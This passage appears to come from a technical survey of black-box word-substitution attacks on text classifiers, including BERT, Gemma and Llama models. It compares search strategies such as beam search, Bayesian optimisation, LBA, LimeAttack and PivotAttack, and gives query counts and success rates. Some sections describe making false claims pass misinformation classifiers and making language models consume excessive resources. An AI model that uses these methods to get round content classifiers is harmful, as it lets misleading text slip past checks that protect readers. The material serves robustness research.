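| Ranked by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 |
| PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 |
| Full greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
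| Beam of 4 | 42.0%, 2,857 | 95.0%, 10,766 | 65.9%, 5,033 |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

Whether ranking words is worth the extra queries depends on the candidate replacements. With HowNet, ranking raised the success rate by almost 20 percentage points and took only 85 more queries. With WordNet, it doubled the number of queries and raised the success rate by 0.4 points. Order can affect success even without a query limit, probably because each replacement makes the text less similar to the original and the total loss of similarity is limited. A random order uses up some of that limit on words that hardly affect the classifier.

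Testing every synonym before making any replacement, as PWWS does, improved results modestly on these reviews. With HowNet, it raised success from 91.9% to 95.1% but took more than three times as many queries as ranking by deletion. PWWS also replaced fewer words. On reviews where every method fooled the model, it changed 4.4% of the words when synonyms came from the embedding space, compared with 6.9% for ranking by deletion.

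Particle swarm search had the highest success rate in all three spaces but used far more queries. In the embedding space, it fooled BERT on 47.2% of reviews with 20,279 queries, compared with 42.7% and 5,546 queries for beam search with a width of eight. On the reviews where every method succeeded, it also changed more of the words, 6.6% compared with 3.2% for beam search. Replacing ranked search with full greedy search is a more efficient use of queries, adding 5.8 percentage points to the success rate for 621 more queries.

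The differences in cost were smaller on short texts. With HowNet candidates, the results were:

| Search method | Short film reviews, BERT | Sentence pairs, BERT | Yelp reviews, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 48.8%, 49 | 82.6%, 30 | 88.3%, 217 |
| Ranked by deletion | 53.6%, 59 | 84.8%, 47 | 95.2%, 230 |
| PWWS | 73.6%, 205 | 86.9%, 116 | 97.3%, 1,212 |
| Full greedy | 78.6%, 214 | 87.3%, 77 | 98.2%, 2,611 |
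| Beam of 8 | 81.2%, 632 | 89.4%, 125 | 98.6%, 13,643 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0%, 1,670 | 89.0%, 477 | 98.3%, 7,408 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4%, 2,039 | 89.1%, 398 | 98.8%, 34,659 |

On the short film reviews, full greedy search beat PWWS by five points and needed only nine more queries. PWWS used more queries than full greedy search in eight of the benchmark's 15 comparisons, all on short texts. Yoo and colleagues therefore doubt that PWWS is worth using, but that is too harsh for long texts. On Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, PWWS fooled BERT slightly more often than full greedy search, with about a third of the queries.

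Ranking can use more queries than the search it is meant to shorten. For sentence pairs in the embedding space, which offered very few candidates, full greedy search succeeded 19.8% of the time with 7 queries on average. Ranking by deletion succeeded 18.5% of the time and needed 22 queries.

Over all 15 comparisons, a beam of eight beat full greedy search by about two points on average, so harmful interactions between replacements were apparently not very common. The genetic algorithm was a poor choice because it used more queries than a beam of eight in 11 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

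Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and ranked search for longer ones. When the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search and particle swarms. Under a strict query budget, ranked search did better than greedy and beam search on both kinds of review when the budget was small, but worse when it was larger. Lv and colleagues later found that BufferSearch, which draws on earlier attacks, fooled the model on several times as many texts as TextFooler and PWWS did when the budget was small.

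### When there is little to search

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, suspected that the benchmark's rules left too little room for a good search method to improve results. They had tried to adapt a successful attack on image classifiers that estimates the direction in which a small change would raise the error most. Their text version queries several neighbours of a word, combines their effects into a direction in the embedding space and moves to the nearest real word. It did little better than existing methods.

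They then tried very simple rules. One takes the words in random order and replaces each with the permitted candidate farthest from it in meaning. Another picks candidates at random and goes through the text repeatedly. Both keep a replacement only if the score improves, so they still need score access, but they test one candidate at a time instead of the whole list. Berger and colleagues ran them with the benchmark's constraints on the embedding space, and again without any constraints. For BERT and short film reviews, the results were:

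| Search method | Constrained: success, queries | Unconstrained: success, queries | Unconstrained: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest candidate | 12.3%, 5 | 78.3%, 11 | 27.1% |
| Repeated random choice | 17.3%, 15 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0%, 30 | 99.8%, 148 | 16.4% |
| Full greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0%, 2,456 | 100%, 4,010 | 10.5% |

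With constraints, random choice matched ranked search with half as many queries. This was partly because it could replace the same word more than once, but mainly because there were few candidates. Among the 65,713 words in the embedding vocabulary, the average number of neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.9 was 0.72, and most words had none. If the twenty-word review were typical of that vocabulary, five or six of its words would have two or three candidates each. That would leave about a thousand combinations instead of 6.7 × 10²⁰, before the other filters remove any.

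Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict and the victim models too easy to fool for the benchmark to show much about search. Their argument is convincing for the embedding space, but they did not repeat the test with HowNet, where full greedy search beat ranked search by 25 points on the same reviews. Without constraints, the better searches also made far fewer changes. Repeated random choice replaced more than a third of the words, four times as many as full greedy search, so a human reader would be much more likely to notice the changes.

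### Learning a model of the scores

All the methods so far use a score mainly to decide which text to keep. Bayesian optimisation uses all past replies to predict the scores of texts that the attacker has not sent. Lee and colleagues applied this to text classifiers. Their score is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the original class, so the attack succeeds when this score reaches 0. The review's score starts at −2.94, and "cordial" raises it to −0.85.

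For a short text, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker queries a few random combinations of candidates.
2. They fit a Gaussian process to the replies. This statistical model predicts a score for any text and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. They consider texts that differ by one word from the best text so far, and calculate how much each might improve on it.
4. From the 100 most promising, they query four that are likely to give different information.
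5. They add the replies to the history, update the model and return to step 3.

The predictions depend on how similar two texts are. Lee and colleagues define the similarity of texts s and s′ as

K(s, s′) = σ² · exp(−Σ 1/β_i),

where the sum runs over the positions at which the two texts have different words, and σ² sets the overall scale. Each position has its own β_i, which the attacker estimates from the replies. If β is 10, a different word in that position reduces the similarity by only 10%, so the model expects the scores to be close. If β is 1, it reduces the similarity by 63%. A small β therefore marks an influential word, and the attacker learns the ranking during the search instead of deleting every word first.

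The model treats all replacements for a word as equally different from each other, so testing "cordial" gives no specific information about "friendly". But it can show that the position matters. Predictions for untested words at that position then become more uncertain, which makes those words more attractive to test.

Step 3 uses the expected improvement,

EI(s) = E[max(g(s) − g*, 0)],

where g(s) is the unknown score of text s and g* is the best score so far. Suppose g* is −0.85. The model predicts −0.90 for one text, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and −1.10 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The expected improvements are 0.02 and 0.13. The attacker should test the second text, although its predicted score is worse, because it has a better chance of a large gain.

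For longer texts, Lee and colleagues search one block of 40 words at a time, starting with the block whose deletion changes the score most. A 215-word review has six blocks, so ranking them takes six queries, plus one for the original text. The attacker can later return to a block and replace a word again or restore the original word.

Once the label flips, the attack uses the same model to look for a text with fewer replacements. This second search can take more queries than the first. On short film reviews with WordNet candidates, the attack used an average of 25 queries to search for a flip and 94 for both searches together. A full ranking of the words by deletion would alone take about 19 queries.

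Lee and colleagues gave each rival attack and their own the same candidates. For BERT, they report these success rates and average queries, including failed attacks:

| Rival attack and texts | Rival | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS, long film reviews | 97.6%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 449 |
| PWWS, news summaries | 57.1%, 367 | 77.4%, 217 |
| TextFooler, long film reviews | 99.1%, 712 | 99.6%, 339 |
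| TextFooler, news summaries | 84.7%, 346 | 96.0%, 154 |
| Attention and hashing, long film reviews | 96.3%, 557 | 98.9%, 372 |
| Particle swarm, short film reviews | 90.9%, 6,299 | 90.9%, 403 |

The results on a larger version of BERT were similar. With Yelp reviews and TextFooler's candidates, success rose from 68.8% to 93.9% while queries fell from 924 to 548. The advantage over particle swarms was almost entirely in using fewer queries. The success rates were identical in six of nine comparisons, which suggests that both searches came close to the highest rate the candidates allowed.

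This is strong evidence that ranked attacks waste queries even when they use few. But the experiments did not include beam search, so they don't show how much of the gain in success comes from the statistical model and how much from being able to revisit words. *Chatter Attack* (2026) has since applied the method beyond classifiers, using a Gaussian process and expected improvement to find prompts that make large language models consume excessive resources.

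### Newer victim models

The victim models in these comparisons date from 2019 or earlier. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) also tests attacks on misinformation classifiers built on Gemma, Google's 2024 family of language models, in sizes of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently safer. When the attacker wanted false claims to pass as true, the best attack on the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, on a measure that combines success with similarity to the original text.

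The number of queries did not rise consistently with model size either. For news articles, the most effective attack took an average of 648 queries against BERT and 1,561 against the larger Gemma. For fact checking, it took 147 against BERT and 142 against Gemma.

Averaged over four victim models, the genetic algorithm had the highest success rate on single sentences, changing the label of 84% with 887 queries, while TextFooler changed 72% with 62 queries. On news articles, BERT-Attack, a ranked search that takes candidates from a language model, succeeded on 90% with 910 queries, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 81% with 1,741. The news results agree with the advice to use ranked search for long texts, but the attacks also used different candidates and filters, so the search method may not be the only cause of the difference.

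An attacker can get a rough score from a language model that returns no probabilities by asking how confident it is in its answer. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a word-substitution attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that relies on this stated confidence. The attack succeeded more often when it could replace more words and choose from more synonyms for each.

A wide search can also exploit weak filters. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search that takes candidates from a language model and can also delete words. Against a classifier trained to resist adversarial texts, the attack succeeded on 97% of propaganda sentences, compared with 32% for BERT-Attack. The search kept 60 texts in the beam and tested 80 candidates for each, using up to 4,800 queries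 per round.

Human judges then examined a sample of its altered texts, nearly all from fact checking and aimed at the same kind of classifier. They found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one case, the attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The search compared meanings only at the end, when choosing among texts that had already fooled the classifier.

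## Attacking with labels only

With labels alone, single changes to the twenty-word review reveal nothing. Labels become informative once the attacker has a version that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the attacker replaces "thin" with "slim", "jokes" with "gags", "leads" with "stars", "warm" with "cordial", "honest" with "frank" and "carry" with "bear", and the classifier labels the result negative. The attacker then restores each original word on its own, which takes six queries. Restoring "thin", "jokes" or "leads" leaves the label negative, but restoring "warm", "honest" or "carry" turns it positive again, so the attack needs those three replacements. A single restoration can flip the label because the classifier gives the altered review a probability of only 0.54 of being negative.

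Most label-only attacks therefore start by finding any altered text that gets a wrong label, however clumsy, and then bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker measures closeness with a sentence encoder on their own computer, which provides a detailed score to guide this part of the search even though the victim model returns only labels.

### Random changes, then a search for similarity

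Maheshwary and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2020, which later papers call HLBB, HLA or HLGA. With X for the original text and F for the victim model, it looks for the text X* that solves

maximise Sim(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X).

The attack picks 30% of the words at random, which is six in the review, and replaces them with random synonyms. It queries the victim model after each replacement and stops when the label changes. Each word has up to 50 synonyms, which come from the same corrected embeddings that TextFooler uses and must match the original word's part of speech.

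This start would almost always fail on the review. If the attacker replaces six of the 11 words that are not stop words, the chance of drawing "cordial", "frank" and "bear" is one in 8,250. Real classifiers are usually easier to fool, because many different combinations of replacements work. In *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a random start left BERT correct on only 1% of short film reviews. The resulting texts were very rough. Against a convolutional network, the start changed between 31% and 43% of the words on average, depending on the dataset, so the software evidently doesn't enforce the 30% limit.

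The later steps keep only texts that already fool the model, so an attack fails if its first step doesn't find one. As Liu and colleagues point out, attacks that start this way have the same success rate. They differ in how many words they change and how much meaning they preserve. The later steps affect success only if an experiment limits the changes. Maheshwary and colleagues discard texts with more than 25% of the words changed, and Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10%.

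After the random start, the attacker restores as many original words as possible. They test each restoration on its own, keep the ones that leave the label wrong, and sort these by how similar the resulting text is to the original. They then make these restorations one after another, stopping before the first that would bring back the correct label. In the six-word version of the review, this takes six queries for the separate tests and up to three for the combined ones. The only substitutes left in the text are "cordial", "frank" and "bear".

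The last stage is a genetic algorithm. Alzantot and colleagues bred texts with a high probability of the target label, which requires scores. Maheshwary and colleagues breed texts that are similar to the original:

1. For each position that still differs from the original, the attacker tries to improve the replacement. They first restore the original word. If that brings back the correct label, they test every synonym and, among those that leave the label wrong, choose the one that makes the text most similar to the original. The improved texts form the first population.
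2. The most similar text passes unchanged into the next generation.
3. The attacker draws a pair of parents, favouring similar texts, and makes 29 children by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. Children with the correct label drop out.
4. The attacker tries to improve one random position in each remaining child, as in step 1, and returns to step 2, for at most 100 generations.

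In the review, step 1 yields no improvement because no other synonym keeps the label negative. With ten candidates per word, checking this takes about 30 queries.

Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, but most of the queries clearly go into improving replacements. With 50 synonyms, each attempt to improve a replacement takes up to 51 queries. The attack can work on each position up to 25 times, so a text with three changed words can use 3,825 queries on improvements, plus up to 2,900 to check children. In two examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the attack used 35 and 2,062 queries. Many of these queries are avoidable because the attack, as described, queries every synonym before comparing similarities. Computing similarity takes no queries, so the attacker could instead query the synonyms from most to least similar and stop at the first one that leaves the label wrong.

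Maheshwary and colleagues also ran the attack on BERT without some of its stages. The table gives the share of words changed and the similarity to the original:

| Stages after the random start | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Restoring words | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
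| Both | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

Restoring original words uses at most two queries per replaced word and removes more than two-thirds of the changes to long film reviews. The genetic search then halves the remaining changes but uses far more queries. Without the restoring stage, the genetic search ran at least five times more slowly.

The search never changes a word that the random start didn't replace. If the start needs five replacements when replacing two other words would have been enough, the attack can only improve the five. High similarity scores don't guarantee good English, either. One successful attack changed "not necessarily for kids" to "not definitely for kids" in a description of a film.

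### Directions in word-vector space

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the population with a single text and improves it in small steps in the space of word vectors. It represents the changes as a matrix P with one row per word. Row p_i is the replacement word's vector minus the original's, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros. To turn a matrix back into a text, the attacker adds each row to the original word's vector and takes the nearest word in that position's candidate set, which includes the original word.

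The attack tries to make the following quantity small:

−λ₁ Sim(X, X′) + λ₂ Σ‖p_i‖² + λ₃ Σ|γ_i|

Here X′ is the altered text, γ_i is the length of row i, and the three λs are weights. The first term rewards similarity of the whole text, the second penalises replacements that are far from the original words, and the third pushes rows to exactly zero, which restores words. One step works like this:

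1. The attacker draws a random matrix U and adds a small multiple of it, βU, to P.
2. Starting from the original text, they insert the replacements that the new matrix calls for, beginning with the longest row. They query after each insertion and stop when the label is wrong. Call the result V.
3. They compare V with the current text X′. If V is more similar to the original, they move P in the direction of U. If it is less similar, they move P the opposite way.
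4. They shorten the rows and set the shortest ones to zero.

In step 3, row i changes by

η[(Sim(X, V) − Sim(X, X′))/β · u_i − 2λ₂p_i],

where η sets the step size and u_i is row i of U. If the similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.83, the first part moves the row along u_i. If it falls to 0.77, the row moves equally far in the other direction.

Ye and colleagues call this gradient-based optimisation, but the gradient is that of the similarity score and doesn't estimate how the victim model's error changes. The attack queries the model for labels only to find how many replacements V needs to fool it, so a text that needs three replacements takes at least three queries per step.

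A single random direction gives little information in such a large space. If each word vector has 300 numbers, the matrix for a 20-word review has 6,000 entries, all adjusted using one comparison of similarities. The vectors of real words are also far apart, so with a small β every row may round back to the word it already represents. The similarity then stays the same and gives no direction. With a large β, several words change at once, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

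*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same difficulty, that an attacker cannot calculate a gradient directly from word replacements. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack repeatedly moves the text close to the point where the label changes, estimates a direction from random samples, and looks for words that fit that direction. To do this, it converts word replacements into continuous vectors and back again. Liu and colleagues argue that both attacks still waste queries because their estimates are inaccurate.

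### Testing a few synonyms instead of fifty

Liu and colleagues' own attack, HQA-Attack, begins with the same random start but recalculates the similarities after every successful restoration, because each one changes the text and the initial ranking soon goes out of date. It then tests the remaining words again, starting with the one whose restoration would increase similarity most. It stops only when restoring any of them would bring back the correct label.

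For the six-word version of the review, this takes between 6 and 15 queries, depending on whether the three unnecessary replacements come first or last in the order. The worst case grows with the square of the number of replaced words. If the attack starts from a version of a long text with many replaced words, this stage can therefore use up a small query budget.

The attack then tries to improve each remaining replacement without testing the whole candidate set. It visits the positions in random order, with a slight preference for those where the replacement is already close to the original word. At each one, it proceeds as follows:

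1. It tests five random synonyms of the original word in the text. Among those that leave the label wrong, it picks the one that makes the text most similar to the original. This is the transition word.
2. It takes five random synonyms of the transition word and calculates how each would change the similarity. This takes no queries.
3. It combines the results into a direction.
4. It looks for a synonym of the original word that lies in this direction from the transition word and leaves the label wrong.

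If s̄ is the similarity with the transition word and s_j is the similarity with its j-th synonym, the direction is

u = Σ α_j (v_j − v̄), with α_j = (s_j − s̄) / Σ|s_l − s̄|,

where v̄ and v_j are the two words' vectors. Suppose two of the five synonyms raise the similarity by 0.03 and 0.01 and the other three lower it by 0.02 each. Their weights are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 three times, so the direction points towards the first two synonyms and away from the rest.

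Improving one position takes at least six queries, five for the transition word and one for the final choice. But if the synonyms in the chosen direction restore the correct label, the attack has to keep trying others. With 50 synonyms, it can take up to 55 queries, slightly more than testing the whole set. This can easily happen when few replacements work. In the review, only "cordial" keeps the label negative in place of "warm", and five random draws from ten synonyms miss it half the time.

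In tests against a convolutional network, restoring original words reduced the share of words changed more than searching for better synonyms did. On news summaries, the full attack changed 8.8% of the words, compared with 11.3% without the synonym search and 16.5% without the restoring stage. On long film reviews, the figures were 3.3%, 3.9% and 17.2%.

### Learning from labels that flip back

The restoring stage produces useful information that these attacks mostly discard. If restoring "warm" turns the label positive again, the attacker learns that this position matters. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) stores such results in a table of weights for words and positions. When a change leaves the label wrong, the attack raises the new word's weight and lowers the position's. When the correct label returns, it makes the opposite adjustments. It uses the table to decide which words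 to restore or replace, and also mixes pairs of successful texts to avoid getting stuck.

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, uses past labels to decide whether a text is worth a query. Guo and colleagues object that earlier attacks settle one position after another and so rule out combinations they have not tried. LBA can instead revisit a position any number of times. It borrows the idea of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which draws samples from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. The method proposes random changes and accepts each with a probability that depends on how good the result looks. Here, the distribution is meant to favour texts that both fool the model and read well.

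After a random start and a round of restoring words, LBA repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random position where the starting text differs from the original and proposes a random synonym for it.
2. It scores the new text with π = A · Q, where A is the weight of the position and Q is the quality of the text.
3. It calculates an acceptance rate α by comparing this score with that of the current text.
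4. It draws a random number between 0 and a constant β. If α is not larger than this number, LBA discards the new text without a query.
5. Otherwise, the new text becomes the current one, and LBA sends it to the victim model. If the label is wrong, LBA restores original words where it can, saves the text if it is the best so far, and updates the position weights.

With c for the current text and c′ for the proposed one, the acceptance rate is

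α = min(1, π(c′) g(c | c′) / (π(c) g(c′ | c))),

where the g terms depend on how similar each text is to the original.

The position weight comes from a count. If f_j is the number of times that changes at position j have led to a wrong label, then

A = exp(f_j) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_n)).

The exponentials turn small differences in the counts into large differences in weight. A position with a count of 5 gets 55 times the weight of one with a count of 1. The counts also keep growing, so a position that does well in the first few queries can crowd out the others before the attack has tested them properly.

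LBA computes quality locally as a weighted sum of four parts. The weights are 50% for the number of changes removed since the start, 25% for similarity of meaning, 15% for grammar and 10% for perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

Two of the printed formulas probably contain mistakes. The perplexity term is larger for less fluent texts but has a positive weight, so it favors awkward wording. The g terms should help the search find texts closer to the original, but they lower the acceptance rate of more similar texts. The theoretical guarantee that Guo and colleagues invoke is also unlikely to apply. Metropolis–Hastings sampling eventually draws from the intended distribution if that distribution stays fixed and the g terms describe how the method actually makes its proposals. In LBA, the distribution changes with every success, and the proposals are uniformly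 random. LBA is better understood as a search that uses sensible rules of thumb.

The rules do seem to help. In a test on short film reviews with BERT, Guo and colleagues ran the attack with each part of the score alone:

| Score used | Accepted texts that fooled BERT | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| Position weights only | 30.6% | 19.6% |
| Both | 28.8% | 14.0% |

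The position weights make each query more likely to succeed, and the quality score keeps the changes small. Guo and colleagues say the limit in this test was 100 queries, but the results for the full attack match those they report elsewhere for a limit of 50.

With so few queries, LBA depends on finding its starting text in only a few of them. Finding that text and completing the first round of restoring words can take a dozen queries or more on a 20-word review, and each later success triggers another round. LBA also can't change words that its starting text left unchanged. Its quality score can miss obvious flaws. In an example that Guo and colleagues present as highly similar and fluent, LBA fooled Llama 2 by replacing "notch" with "buttocks" in a review that praised a restaurant's "top notch" service.

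### Starting from the original text

Two other attacks start from the original text. They avoid the clumsy random start and the queries needed to repair it, but they have to find influential words while the classifier's label is still correct. LimeAttack, by Zhu and colleagues, does this by masking several words at once. It adapts LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on similar inputs.

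For a text of n words, LimeAttack makes n versions with random words masked and queries the victim model once for each. It then fits the linear model

g = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θ_n z_n,

where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. If g is to predict whether the original label survives, a large θ_i means that the label tends to change when word i is missing. The attack ranks the words by these coefficients. LIME is supposed to give more weight to versions closer to the original text, but with the formula and settings that Zhu and colleagues print, all the weights are almost equal.

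LimeAttack can rank words only if some of the masked versions change the label, and for the twenty-word review none would. If masking has the same effect as deletion and the effects add up in logits, masking all four words of praise ("warm", "honest", "performances" and "carry") still leaves a probability of 0.57 for "positive", so LimeAttack would get the same label 20 times.

Suppose instead that the review started at 0.80. Masking "warm" and "honest" together would then flip the label, although masking either one alone would not. If each version loses half its words at random, about 28% of the versions are labelled negative, or five or six out of 20. This is enough for a rough ranking, but the attack is estimating 21 coefficients from 20 yes-or-no answers, so chance strongly affects the result. *PivotAttack* cites a film review containing the words "hard to resist his enthusiasm", in which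 LimeAttack ranked "even" and "it" highest.

Ranking the words helps an attack even when the ranking is unreliable. With a limit of 1,000 queries, LimeAttack fooled BERT on 39.3% of short film reviews, compared with 30.1% when it chose words at random.

After ranking the words, LimeAttack runs a beam search, starting by testing every synonym of the most important word. If one changes the label, the attack ends. If none does, it has no scores for judging which texts came closest, so it keeps a mixture of three texts very similar to the original, three very different ones and three random ones. It then tests every synonym of the next word in each of these. The mixture balances preserving the meaning against moving towards a different label. It fooled BERT on more reviews than keeping only the most similar texts (35.8%) or only the least similar ones (31.5%).

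This search uses most of the queries. With 50 synonyms per word, the first word takes up to 50 queries, and each later word takes up to 450, because the attack tests every synonym in nine texts. On a 20-word review, a limit of 100 queries covers the ranking, the first word and 30 versions with a second word changed. The attack therefore succeeds mainly when changing one well-chosen word is enough. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results at that limit, where successful attacks changed 5% to 6% of the words in short film reviews, or about one word each. Without a limit, LimeAttack averaged 821 queries per short film review against BERT.

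On long texts, ranking the words takes too many queries. The Yahoo questions in the experiments average 151 words, so querying one masked version per word would use up a budget of 100 queries before the attack tested any synonyms. Zhu and colleagues still report results for these texts with that budget, so they presumably used fewer masked versions or did not count them all.

### Words that keep the label in place

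*PivotAttack* criticises LimeAttack for scoring words separately. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that is enough to preserve the label even when other words are missing. For a group S, the attack masks random words outside S and records how often the label survives. With x for the original text, f for the victim model and z for a randomly masked text that keeps every word in S, the retention of S is

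p_S = E[1(f(z) = f(x))],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The retention is simply the probability that the label survives.

Take the version of the review that starts at 0.80, and suppose the attack masks each unprotected word half the time. Retention is 0.72 if the attack protects no words, 0.91 if it protects "honest" and 0.97 if it protects "warm". No other single word gives higher retention than "warm", so the attack would choose it first. Replacing "warm" with "cordial" is enough to flip the label of this version.

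The attack starts with an empty group and adds one word at a time, each time choosing the word that gives the highest retention. It stops when the retention is probably at least 0.85. In one film review, "great" gave the highest retention of any single word but fell short of the threshold, and "great" and "character" together passed it.

The attack estimates each group's retention from a limited number of queries, so it must choose which groups to query more. *PivotAttack* treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. Here each arm is a group, and trying it means querying one masked text. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same. An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, repeatedly tests the groups that are hardest to tell apart, not the ones that are clearly worse.

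To judge which groups are still in doubt, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for each retention. If p̂ is the share of N tests in which the label survived, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which

d(p̂, q) < β(K, t) / N, where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The function d measures how badly a true retention of q would fit an observed share of p. The bounds move closer together as N grows. The other quantity depends on the number of groups, K, and the round, t:

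β(K, t) = ln(λKt^α/δ) + ln ln(λKt^α/δ),

where λ and α are constants and δ is the accepted risk of error. For 20 words in the first round, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.85, β is about 4.3. If the label survives all five tests of a word, the lower bound is only 0.42. It takes 27 tests without a single failure to raise the lower bound above 0.85.

The attack can't run many such tests. *PivotAttack* reserves 80% of the budget for finding the pivot set, or 80 queries out of 100. Testing each of 20 words five times would take 100 queries, unless the attack counts one masked text as a test of every word left in place. When the 80 queries run out, the attack takes the group with the best estimate so far.

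The settings also make the algorithm's guarantee almost worthless. KL-LUCB guarantees that the chosen group's retention is within ε of the best one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. *PivotAttack* sets ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the guarantee is only that the group's retention, which ranges from 0 to 1, is within 0.9 of the best with a probability of at least 15%.

Before looking for a pivot set, the attack tries to discard texts whose labels it is unlikely to change. It masks random words in five copies of the text and stops if the label seems too stable. The original review, which starts with a probability of 0.95, would keep its label every time, so the attack would drop it even though "cordial", "frank" and "bear" together fool the classifier. The version that starts at 0.80 keeps its label in all five tests 19% of the time. When it does, the lower bound is 0.97, so the attack would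 probably drop this version too, although one swap is enough to fool the classifier.

Once the attack has a pivot set, it replaces each word in the set with whichever of its 50 nearest words keeps the text most similar to the original. A limit on the share of changed words becomes stricter as the remaining budget shrinks. If the attack runs out of pivot words, it replaces other words in the order set by its existing retention estimates. With only about 20 queries left, it can't explore many synonyms, and the most similar one may not change the label.

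*PivotAttack* removes components in two experiments. The first attacks a recurrent network with 100 queries per text, and the second uses 300 queries against a model that the paper does not name. The success rates were:

| Version of the attack | Query budget | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random words as the pivot set | 100 | 13.7% | 46.0% |
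| Fixed limit on changed words | 100 | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Random order for the other words | 100 | 16.6% | 50.2% |
| Full attack | 300 | 15.2% | 49.8% |
| No discarding of stable texts | 300 | 13.8% | 47.9% |
| No bandit algorithm | 300 | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| No final check of the chosen group | 300 | 14.8% | 49.5% |

Choosing the pivot set carefully helps, but less than its share of the queries would suggest. When random words replaced the pivot set, the attack kept 82% of its success rate on Yelp reviews and 91% on short film reviews. Choosing words at random takes no queries, and it is unclear whether that version could use the saved queries to test more synonyms.

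It is unclear why discarding stable texts helps. The query budget applies to each text separately, so giving up on one leaves no extra queries for the others and can't directly raise the success rate. Perhaps the software skips only the search for a pivot set and still replaces words. The final check made little difference because the attack rarely reached it.

*PivotAttack* names the bandit algorithm's high query use as its main limitation, because it rules out a beam search over groups. The reasoning behind pivot sets also has a gap. Retention shows that a group is sufficient to keep the label, but an attacker needs words that are necessary for it. Suppose either "warm" or "honest" is enough to keep the review positive. Protecting "warm" then preserves the label every time, so the attack selects it as the pivot set, but replacing "warm" doesn't change the label while "honest" remains. The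 attack would have to find "honest" with whatever is left of the last fifth of its budget.

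## Attacks that do most of their work away from the victim

PivotAttack searches for the influential words from scratch in every new text, although much of what it finds would apply to other texts. A word like "warm" probably influences many sentiment classifiers across many positive reviews. An attacker who learns about such words in advance can send fewer queries at test time, but needs something that TextFooler doesn't require, such as labelled reviews, a surrogate model, a record of earlier queries or a capable language model.

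### Learning the ranking from other reviews

*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the victim model. It trains a ranking model on labelled texts from a related source, such as Yelp reviews when the victim model classifies film reviews. In this model, a selector picks a fixed number of words from each review, and a classifier tries to predict the review's label from those words alone. Because the two train together, the selector learns to pick the words that reveal most about the label. Formally, training aims to maximise I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected words X_S and the label Y.

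After training, the attacker discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words in the target text. The rest of the attack is the same as in TextFooler, so it still needs the victim's scores.

For the twenty-word review, this saves the 20 deletion queries and cuts TextFooler's total from 61 to 41, if the selector ranks the words equally well. But "thin" and "tired" are strong clues to the label in most reviews, so the selector might rank them near the top. Testing their synonyms would take 20 queries and cancel the saving.

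Something similar happened in the experiments:

| Victim model and texts | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, learned ranking | Accuracy under attack, TextFooler | Accuracy under attack, learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, long film reviews | 980.5 | 873.5 | 11.88% | 11.32% |
| BERT, short film reviews | 181.6 | 184.1 | 13.59% | 13.34% |
| Convolutional network, long film reviews | 444.0 | 404.5 | 0.60% | 0.61% |
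| Recurrent network, Amazon film reviews | 392.7 | 369.3 | 2.15% | 2.38% |

The attack stayed about as effective, but the largest saving in any test was 12%. Skipping the deletions should have saved about 215 queries per long film review, but with BERT it saved only 107, so the learned ranking led to about 108 extra synonym tests. It also led the attack to change 22 words instead of 18.7.

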